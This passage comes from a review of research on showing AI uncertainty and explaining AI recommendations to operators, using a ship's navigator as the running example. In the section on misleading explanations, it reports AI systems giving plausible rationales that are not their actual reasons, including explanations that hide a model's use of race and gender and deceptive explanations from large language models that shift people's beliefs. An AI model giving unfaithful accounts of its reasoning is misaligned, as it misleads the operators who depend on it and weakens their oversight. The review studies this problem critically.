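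Drivers with the heartbeat display had better situation awareness before the critical moment and took over more safely. Eye tracking indicated that they could adjust where they looked as uncertainty changed. But their workload rose, and they did worse on the search task. Part of this trade-off is probably unavoidable, because drivers have to look away from the tablet to watch the road.

Kunze and colleagues also describe two earlier driving studies. In one, a drawing of an uncertain face appeared in unclear situations and increased drivers' safety margins. In the other, seven bars represented the automation's current ability. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who did not, but took over faster when they had to.

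The different tasks may explain why drivers benefited and the students choosing vehicles did not. The students only had to examine each recommendation, so a label could not alert them to one they would otherwise have overlooked. The drivers were busy with another task, and the heartbeat indicated when to stop it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft make a similar suggestion about graded alarms, which distinguish a possible danger from a likely one. Graded alarms had improved performance in experiments where participants also had a second task.

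A navigator supervising the system while writing up the log is more like the drivers. However, the heartbeat experiment can't separate the effect of the uncertainty information from that of the red flash. A flash with no information might also have made drivers look up, at least until they learned to ignore it.

### Ward managers reading shaded areas

Professionals can find uncertainty displays hard to read too. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a planning tool with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a hospital (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. One version showed only the forecast line. Another added a shaded 95 per cent range around the line, and a button that opened a note explaining that a wider area meant a less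 certain forecast.

Participants identified the days that needed a schedule change almost perfectly with either version. But when asked which days had the least certain forecast of absences, they scored only 0.31 on a scale where 1 means naming all the right days and no wrong ones. They scored 0.38 when asked which days had the most certain forecast of care needs. They were also less confident in their decisions with the shaded range (3.9 out of 7) than without it (5.0).

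The shaded range is meant to show that a forecast may be wrong, so lower confidence is not necessarily a fault. But participants often misread which forecasts were uncertain, which makes it hard to call their lower confidence appropriate. They may have felt generally uneasy rather than doubtful about particular days.

A third version added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened. The score for identifying the least certain absence forecasts rose to 0.50, but the score for identifying the most certain forecasts of care needs fell to 0.28, and neither change was statistically significant. Everyone used this version last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

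The participants were planning shifts weeks ahead and had time to study the screen. A navigator in live traffic would have less time but more practice with distances and projected tracks. Before relying on a shaded area around the tanker's path, a designer should ask navigators to point to the least certain part of it.

### Conditions the system was not built for

A confidence figure usually comes from the same data and software as the recommendation, so the same fault can make both unreliable. If a collision-avoidance system has not detected a fishing boat, it may steer towards the boat while correctly calculating a 98 per cent chance of passing a tanker safely.

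Systems that learn from examples can also fail when conditions differ from those in their training. Suppose the developers trained the collision-avoidance system on merchant ships in open water, and a ship using it enters a bay full of boats towing nets. The software has no category for such boats, so it may classify each one as a small cargo vessel with high confidence. Developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but models trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake.

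An interface can instead show **operating limits**, the conditions under which the developers have tested the system. Ordinary instruments can monitor some of these, such as visibility and wave height, without relying on the model's confidence. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) describes a similar idea in automated cars, which prompt the driver to take over when they leave the conditions they were designed for. It also notes that dense traffic and bad weather make taking over harder, so a warning is more useful before the car reaches the limit.

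*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested an early alert about uncertainty in an online simulation with 60 people. When the alert came before the request to take over, participants felt better prepared and better understood the reason for the request. These results were mostly ratings, which don't establish that people would drive more safely.

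In the driving simulator study *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) found that indicating the automation's limits through more than one sense improved drivers' attention and their awareness of which mode the automation was in, but only in some contexts. They compared this interface with a basic visual one, so the extra signals may have helped as much as the information about limits.

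**Missing inputs** are easier to detect. The screen can show that no AIS reports have arrived for three minutes, or that part of the radar picture is blank. The letters DR on the Royal Majesty were this kind of warning, but they were too small and too familiar to work. The fishing boat is a different case because the radar is working but gets no usable echo from it. A better display would shade the part of the chart where the radar cannot reliably detect small wooden boats in the present waves, so the navigator could see that an area that looks empty might still contain boats.

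An **unfamiliar-input warning** alerts the operator when the current data differ too much from the training data. It might catch the boats towing nets, but not the undetected fishing boat, which leaves nothing in the data to compare. A crew could also easily learn to disregard the warning because of false alarms. Suppose 5 encounters in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the warning catches 90 per cent of them but also sounds in 5 per cent of ordinary encounters. It will sound about 54 times, and only four or five of those warnings will be real.

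The National Academies called in 2022 for research on how to show that an AI system is near its limits, especially when the system can't detect this itself. The heartbeat experiment tested an easier case, in which the display accurately tracked the fog, so it does not show how drivers would do if the fog thickened but the heartbeat stayed at 50.

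## Explaining a single recommendation, and how much it improves decisions

A navigator who sees a low confidence figure knows that the recommended turn may be wrong, but not where the mistake might lie. An explanation of that one recommendation could help the navigator find it. Software can produce such explanations even for a model too complex for anyone to read directly. Experimenters have mostly tested feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactual explanations.

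### How software produces an explanation

A feature attribution assigns each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. One widely used method, LIME, repeatedly makes small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. For images, the result is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output.

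Suppose an AI system in the ship's engine room estimates the risk that a pump will soon fail, using its temperature and vibration. With invented numbers:

| What the system knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither reading | 0.10 |
| Temperature only | 0.30 |
| Vibration only | 0.20 |
| Both readings | 0.60 |

Together, the readings raise the risk by 0.50. To divide this rise, the Shapley method adds the readings one at a time, in every possible order. If temperature comes first, it adds 0.20 and vibration then adds 0.30. If vibration comes first, it adds 0.10 and temperature then adds 0.40. The shares are the averages over the two orders:

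Temperature = (0.20 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.30

Vibration = (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20

The shares always add up to the total, here 0.50, but they don't show how much of it comes from the two readings occurring together. On their own, the readings would add only 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from their combination, and the method splits it equally between them. An engineer who sees only the two shares can't tell that heat and vibration together add more than the sum of their separate effects, and that might be the best clue to what is wrong with the pump.

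The shares also depend on how the software handles an unknown reading. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills in typical values, and different typical values produce different shares. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate the shares from a sample.

The software finds similar examples by comparing the current readings with past cases, then shows the closest ones with their outcomes. The engineer might see three earlier occasions with nearly the same temperature and vibration, two of which ended in a breakdown. How useful these examples are depends on how the software measures similarity. A case with matching readings may be a poor guide if it comes from a different model of pump.

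To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. If the alarm sounds at a risk of 0.50, the explanation might be that the alarm would have stayed silent at 78 degrees instead of 90. Less vibration might also have kept it silent, so the software has to choose which change to show. The explanation describes the model and not necessarily the pump, so cooling the pump might stop the alarm without repairing a worn bearing.

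On the bridge, the three kinds would answer different questions about a recommended right turn:

| Kind of explanation | Question | What the navigator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Why this recommendation? | The tanker's bearing counted most, followed by its speed |
| Similar examples | What happened in cases like this? | Three past crossings in which a right turn left more than a mile |
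| Counterfactual | What would have changed it? | If the tanker were 3 knots slower, the system would hold its course |

### How much explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments on all three kinds (XAI means explainable AI). Haag searched three databases, found 786 records after removing duplicates, and then followed citations to and from the relevant ones. Twenty-seven reports, containing 33 studies, met the criteria. Each study had to score decisions as right or wrong, show the explanation during the task, and include a control group with either no support or AI advice alone.

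Haag excluded experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect their results with the next. He also left out tasks in which participants only had to guess what the model would predict. He dropped eight reports because they lacked the necessary statistics and their authors did not reply to requests for them.

| AI advice with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Difference in accuracy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
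|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice outperforms about 70 per cent of people with no support, but only about 54 per cent of people with the advice alone. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, adding the explanation raises accuracy by about 0.9 of a point. The two comparisons draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice.

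Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were a lack of information about how researchers assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants after the experiment began. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding an explanation | 95% interval |
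|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The gain is larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the differences between the groups are statistically significant. (Haag also calls the middle result significant, with p = 0.02, but that doesn't fit an interval that includes zero.) Without the high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The best estimate is therefore probably the 0.05 from the low-risk studies, which is compatible with no benefit or a small one.

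The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and a test for differences was not significant (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the kind of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes both moderate harm and modest benefit. Haag's counterfactual group also includes rules that state which changes would leave the output the same, although counterfactuals state which changes would alter it.

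The analysis has several limits that matter for operators. It covers only classification, so it would include deciding whether to turn or hold course, but not how many degrees to turn. It measures only accuracy, so it would show no benefit from an explanation that let the navigator decide just as well in half the time, or one that helped only on the next voyage. In some studies, the people who had advice without an explanation also saw a confidence figure, which may have left less for an explanation to add.

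Few of the participants were professional operators doing their own jobs. The tasks included predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan, spotting fake hotel reviews, finding rotten strawberries and deciding whether a mushroom was safe to eat. At least one study recruited people in medicine to make neurology diagnoses, and found no consistent improvement in accuracy.

Other reviews also found that the average benefit is small or uncertain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved performance, but they often had no effect or even made it worse. Benefits were less common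 for tasks about the image than for tasks about the AI. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the method of producing the maps had surprisingly little influence.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

A stricter test compares the performance of a person and an AI working together against that of whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this test to 370 effects in their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

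This result is compatible with Haag's, because advice can improve a person's decisions without making them as good as the AI's. In the earlier example of 100 simulated encounters, the navigator was right 70 times alone and 79 times with the AI's advice, but the AI was right 80 times.

In that meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence changed the outcome.

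Newer studies have not reversed the finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find and screen studies and extract the results under a preregistered protocol. Its estimate of −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18, is in the same direction as the earlier one. AI agents may misread papers, so the exact figure could be off.

When a person and a system see the same photograph or table, the person can contribute only a different judgement. A navigator can also see things the system has not detected, such as the lights of a fishing boat, so these findings don't imply that a ship would be safer without its navigator. The experiments suggest that a navigator who overrules the system on matters it handles better, such as calculating a passing distance, will usually make the decision worse. A useful explanation would help the navigator recognise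 when the system is missing information and when it is better placed to judge.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Explanations can improve decisions much more than they do on average. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which professionals did realistic versions of their own work. Haag's analysis does not include these experiments.

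The first took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to go through 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approve or reject each board. An AI system gave every board a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 meant a defect was likely. One group saw only the score and a picture of a faultless board. The other also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Fifty-six workers took part, and the analysis covers the 48 who finished in time and did not simply approve everything. They had almost 14 years of experience on average.

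The second experiment used the same design with 113 radiologists in the United States. They viewed 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. The heatmap marked the areas that most influenced the AI's score. The researchers did not tell participants in either experiment how accurate the AI was.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty boards that people identified and the share of faultless boards that they passed. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because anyone who approved every board would have scored 86 per cent.

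| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
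| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |
| Seconds per image | 10.7 | 10.3 | |

Converted roughly into standard deviations, the improvement in balanced accuracy from the heatmaps was about 1.0 in the factory and 0.5 among the radiologists, compared with Haag's average of 0.09. The heatmaps did not slow anyone down. Both groups had lower balanced accuracy than the AI alone when they worked without a heatmap, as the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues would suggest for a task at which the AI is better. With a heatmap, both groups scored slightly higher than the AI.

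The factory workers became better at recognising both right and wrong predictions, whereas the radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists found no more lesions with the heatmap than without it, and their whole gain came from healthy patients. The figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77 per cent of the healthy X-rays with the heatmap and 68 per cent without it, which would spare some patients an unnecessary scan.

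The evidence about wrong predictions is thin, however. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only five images in each experiment (two missed faults and three false alarms). The factory workers' improvement from 86.4 to 96.9 per cent was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about half an image per worker. The radiologists' decline amounts to about a third of an image each, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it.

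Because the AI was right about the other 45 X-rays, agreeing with it more often was enough to improve accuracy. With a heatmap, the average radiologist judged about 39.5 of the 50 images correctly, up from roughly 35.5. A radiologist who always followed the AI would have judged 45 correctly but missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions. Whether the radiologists with heatmaps outperformed the AI therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm. If the AI had been less accurate, the same increase in agreement would have improved accuracy less.

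Both experiments were also limited to heatmaps for visual inspection, and faults were more common than in the participants' normal work. The sessions were too short to show whether people would keep examining the heatmap after months in which the AI was nearly always right.

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The workers' expertise probably helped a little, but it does not explain most of the gap between these results and the average.

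### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes another reason why results differ so much. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the answer or solve the maze, which may take minutes. If the system draws a path to the exit, the person can trace it in seconds to check whether it crosses a wall.

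Most feature attributions don't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI system wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they seem to support the classification, but the reader has to read the whole review to discover the mistake. Highlighting works well for a factual question such as where Albert Einstein was born. If the system highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm, the reader can check the answer by reading only that sentence.

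An explanation can also lead a person to reject a right answer, because the system may have reached it for a bad reason that the person notices. To avoid this mistake, the person has to solve the problem from scratch, which saves no time. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation can settle the answer when the decision is due, because the outcome also depends on later events.

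Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. In all five tasks where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did better together in only three of the other 24 tasks, which included the apartment prices described earlier, and in those three, showing people the AI's advice and confidence score without an explanation had the same effect.

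The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known. Whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement, and they describe it as a matter of degree, so it would be easy to class an explanation as checkable because it had worked. Testing the idea properly requires an experimenter to vary in advance how much effort checking takes, then see whether people's decisions change.

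In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measured overreliance on a simulated AI in five online studies with 731 participants. Participants had to pick the real exit of a maze from four possible ones. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone.

In the first study, half of the participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in a further analysis, also improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as people weighing effort against benefit. People can easily solve a small maze themselves, so the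 path saves them little effort, but in a large maze tracing the path is far easier than finding the exit alone.

A simpler possible reason is that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the small mazes to begin with, so the highlighted path had fewer errors to prevent. The second study avoids this problem by changing the explanation and keeping the mazes the same. Some participants received the path as a list of moves ("left, up, right") instead of a line on the maze. The list contained the same information but was much harder to follow, and it did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

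Making the mistake more obvious helped further. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. People apparently decide, at least in part, how much checking is worth their while.

On the bridge, checks would be worth making more often if they took less effort. In the earlier example, a check took 3 units of effort and was worthwhile only if the system's chance of being right was below 94 per cent. If an explanation reduces the effort to 1 unit, checking is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 98 per cent. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as a fresh look at the radar, the threshold stays at 94 per cent, and the navigator may as well look at the radar.

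This account fits the factory experiment well. The heatmap highlighted one place on the board, which the worker could compare with the picture of a faultless board. The radiologists' heatmap could not show whether a highlighted shadow was a lesion, so they had to judge that themselves, and their gain was smaller. Easier checking did not make the factory workers faster, but they may have used the time they saved to check more carefully. Fok and Weld had listed heatmaps for classifying images among the explanations that don't allow verification. The same kind of explanation can therefore allow verification in one task but not in another, which could be why Haag found no reliable difference between kinds of explanation.

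Explanations had an important advantage in the maze studies. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who looked could find the mistake. Real systems often make mistakes that are not visible in this way. The participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer beyond their fee and nothing else to attend to.

### What the navigator could check

If the system explains a recommended turn by listing that the tanker's bearing counted for 45 per cent and its speed for 30, the navigator can check almost nothing. If it draws the predicted track on the chart, the navigator can see whether the track keeps clear of the tanker and the shallow water, and whether it runs towards the lights of the fishing boat that the system has missed. The most checkable explanation of a turn may thus be the kind of line that a transparent display would show anyway, and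 it need not reveal how the system chose the turn. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning matters less than whether the person can use it to check the answer. Faithfulness matters more if the navigator is trying to learn how the system works.

However, a single track lets the navigator check only part of a recommendation. In the maze, a path that crosses a wall must be wrong, but another path might still lead out. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits in which the person must find the nearest one. They predict that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would help little, because the other two might be closer, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would make the answer easy to check. Similarly, one track can show the navigator that a right turn is safe, but not that it is the best choice.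 To show that, the display would also have to draw the main alternatives, which would make the chart more crowded.

People who can't check a particular recommendation may still learn when a system tends to be wrong, provided they find out how its recommendations turn out. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found that only 10 told any participants the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

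The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effects, and none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because a person who sees which explanations accompanied mistakes can learn which ones to doubt.

Such feedback would be incomplete at sea. A navigator who follows the recommended turn learns how far away the tanker passed, but not what would have happened on the old course. Near misses are also rare, so the navigator would mostly learn that everything went well. A simulator could fill these gaps by running the same encounter with and without the turn, and by including enough wrong recommendations for the navigator to learn what the explanations for them look like.

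## When explanations lead operators to accept wrong advice

Explanations add little to people's accuracy on average, but they can raise it when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong. If the system is right 84 per cent of the time, a one-percentage-point gain on right advice almost offsets a five-point loss on wrong advice. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the same gain would offset a 99-point loss.

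Explanations can cause errors in at least four ways. On the ship's bridge, they might look like this:

- The explanation makes any advice more persuasive. The system recommends a right turn towards the fishing boat it has not detected, and adds that the ship must give way to the tanker. The note is true and has nothing to do with the boat, but the navigator is now readier to accept the turn.
- The explanation is plausible but does not reflect how the system produced the recommendation. The system chose the turn mainly to save fuel, and the software attached the note about the rules afterwards. The navigator checks the rules and never questions the weight given to fuel.
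- The explanation is wrong although the advice is right. The turn is safe, but the explanation names the wrong ship. The navigator may reject a good turn, or accept it and learn something false.
- The explanation changes what the navigator looks at later. After months of notes about other ships' speeds, the navigator watches speed and pays less attention to bearing.

### Arguments for whatever the system recommends

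Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the persuasive effect of explanations with 1,626 online workers. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and others answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the test questions. In the earlier studies they examined, the AI had been much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results.

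Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Participants learned the right answer after each case. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90 per cent, which they could not have done by copying the AI.

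Bansal and colleagues found that people with an AI's help did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw its main reasons. Explaining the recommended answer often raised accuracy when the recommendation was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and the law questions when the recommendation was wrong.

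For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so participants may have noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and learned to discount its advice. A navigator whose system fails once in a thousand encounters would have few chances to learn this.

The separate results for right and wrong advice are weaker evidence than the overall result. Everyone doing a task saw the same seven or eight wrong recommendations, so a few unusual reviews or questions could have produced much of the pattern. The AI's confidence figures also left explanations little to add, since seven of the eight reviews it misjudged in each set were in the half where its confidence was lower. Explanations might help more where confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy, but they could also do more harm there.

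### Reasons that are not the system's own

No software of the time could explain the AI's answers to the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations. The researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations for right answers and made up supporting arguments in the same tone and of similar length for wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it that was unrelated to how the AI had chosen it, and their accuracy fell.

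In the review tasks, one group saw highlights produced by LIME, which estimates what influenced the model, and another saw passages that a researcher had picked as convincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an estimate of the model's actual reasons apparently helped people no more than reasons someone else had supplied. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the hand-picked passages rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

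These results don't isolate the harm of an unfaithful explanation, because the law questions had no faithful explanations to compare against. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer might have exposed the flaw or been just as convincing. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, came closer to testing this. They showed people with legal expertise explanations of a bail-decision model that used race and gender. When an explanation omitted those two factors and named related ones instead, people were more willing to trust the model. The experiment measured trust, not the quality of bail decisions, but participants who saw these explanations lacked the information they needed to object.

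Software that writes fluent text can easily produce explanations that lead operators to accept wrong advice. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

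Most experiments on overreliance vary only whether the advice is right. Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, also varied whether the explanation was right. They asked 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds, to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. Each person saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation, so the advice was right half the time.

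The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or the three photographs that the AI treated as most similar to it. An explanation counted as right if it matched the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. For example, if the AI mistook a sparrow for a certain kind of finch, three photographs of that kind of finch counted as a right explanation.

These consistent photographs misled even experts. A test had classed 83 of the participants as experts, and 42 of them saw photographs. Their relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers they kept after wrong advice, was 0.29 when the photographs fitted the advice and 0.57 when they did not. The pattern did not appear among the other 41 experts, who read sentences instead.

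In about 60 per cent of the cases where advice and explanation were both wrong, however, the mismatched photographs seem to have shown the kind of bird that participants were trying to identify. An expert who had answered correctly would then have seen three pictures supporting that answer. The gap between 0.29 and 0.57 therefore reflects both the persuasiveness of coherent explanations and the help that participants got from mismatched photographs that happened to show the right bird.

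When the advice was right, mismatched photographs made non-experts less likely to correct their own mistakes, lowering relative AI reliance by 0.26. A wrong sentence lowered it by only 0.03. This fits earlier research described in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which misleading pictures were often more persuasive than errors in text. In that research, people who noticed a flawed explanation for right advice mostly tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubting the advice. They were more likely to question the advice when the text and the picture contradicted each other.

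Whether the explanation was right had no significant effect on final accuracy across all participants. For experts, some effects cancelled out because mismatched photographs made them reject both right and wrong advice more often. Non-experts were less accurate on average with wrong explanations than with right ones (43 versus 49 per cent with text, and 37 versus 49 per cent with photographs). An experimenter who looked only at the overall test would miss these differences and conclude that wrong explanations are harmless.

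Cabitza and Natali (2024) also studied correct advice with misleading explanations, using logic puzzles. The explanations influenced participants even though the advice was correct, which the researchers call a halo effect. An operator who accepts the correct turn for a wrong reason has not yet made a mistake, but may apply that reason to the next encounter.

### What people take into the next case

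Spitzer and colleagues ran another experiment to test what people retained. The 160 participants, in four groups of 40, classified buildings into three architectural styles. They classified six buildings alone, then 12 with or without AI help, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct, but the researchers had prompted a language model to write explanations that were either correct or described features of another style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their answers.

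| Help during the 12 buildings | Right answers with help | Right answers afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who saw wrong explanations did significantly worse during the task than those who saw correct ones, but not significantly worse than those who saw only the advice. Afterwards, they described the styles significantly less well than the advice-only group did. They may have absorbed false descriptions while still copying the right labels, and a ship's navigator who did the same would perform well until the system failed.

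The researchers also conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone later, but their figures give little support for this. Between the first six buildings and the last six, accuracy rose by 11.2 points with wrong explanations, 13.8 with advice only and 13.7 with right explanations. These gains did not differ significantly. The group with right explanations finished highest partly because it started about 7 points above the advice-only group. Accuracy fell in every group once the AI's help ended, but mostly because people had lost advice that was always right.

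Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, examined more directly whether explanations change how people weigh evidence. Laypeople played an investment game, and property professionals estimated asking prices for German apartments. Participants received no predictions, predictions alone, or predictions with an explanation of how much each factor had contributed. Explanations changed how much weight people gave to the factors and what they believed about how the factors worked. These changes carried over to related decisions for which the AI had given no advice.

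People were more inclined to accept the AI's weights when the explanation agreed with what they already believed, so some misconceptions persisted and even grew. If a navigator already thinks that fast ships are the main danger, an explanation that gives speed a large weight would strengthen that belief, while one that gives it a small weight might have little effect. Over a year, accurate explanations could leave this navigator with a more lopsided mental model than before. Nobody has shown that this happens on ships, and an investment game is very different from a watch at sea, but experiments that score each decision separately could not detect it.

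*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on wrong explanations. The studies it reviews measured how accurate people were with the AI's help, not how well they understood the model. A fall in accuracy could mean that people learned something false from an explanation, or only that they trusted the AI less because of it. The distinction matters because false beliefs need correcting through training, while a loss of trust may be a reasonable response to a bad explanation.

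### Clinicians with a biased model and unsafe doses

Hospital experiments test whether professional training protects people from these errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which could have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

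| Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy | Change from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered at most 2.3 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. They did not increase the harm, so the result is not evidence that the images made wrong advice more persuasive. But they failed as the safeguard hospitals might have wanted. To use them this way, a clinician has to know that the highlighted area of an X-ray shows no evidence of pneumonia, and that this is a reason to disregard the prediction. The clinicians worked through an online survey, without a patient or colleagues, so accuracy on a ward could be higher or lower.

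*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked as they chose doses for patients in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors chose a dose, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation, and then chose again. They looked longer at the recommendation when it was unsafe, but not noticeably longer at any of the explanations.

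Intensive-care doctors don't need an explanation to suspect a dose that is far too high. The doctors' gaze suggests that they noticed the problem and did not turn to the explanation to investigate it. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how long they had looked at them, so a designer would have learned little from the ratings about how much the doctors used the explanations. Nineteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and gaze does not show whether someone understood an explanation. The clinicians in the X-ray experiment had a different problem, because a wrong diagnosis can look as reasonable as a right one.

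### Making people decide first, or wait

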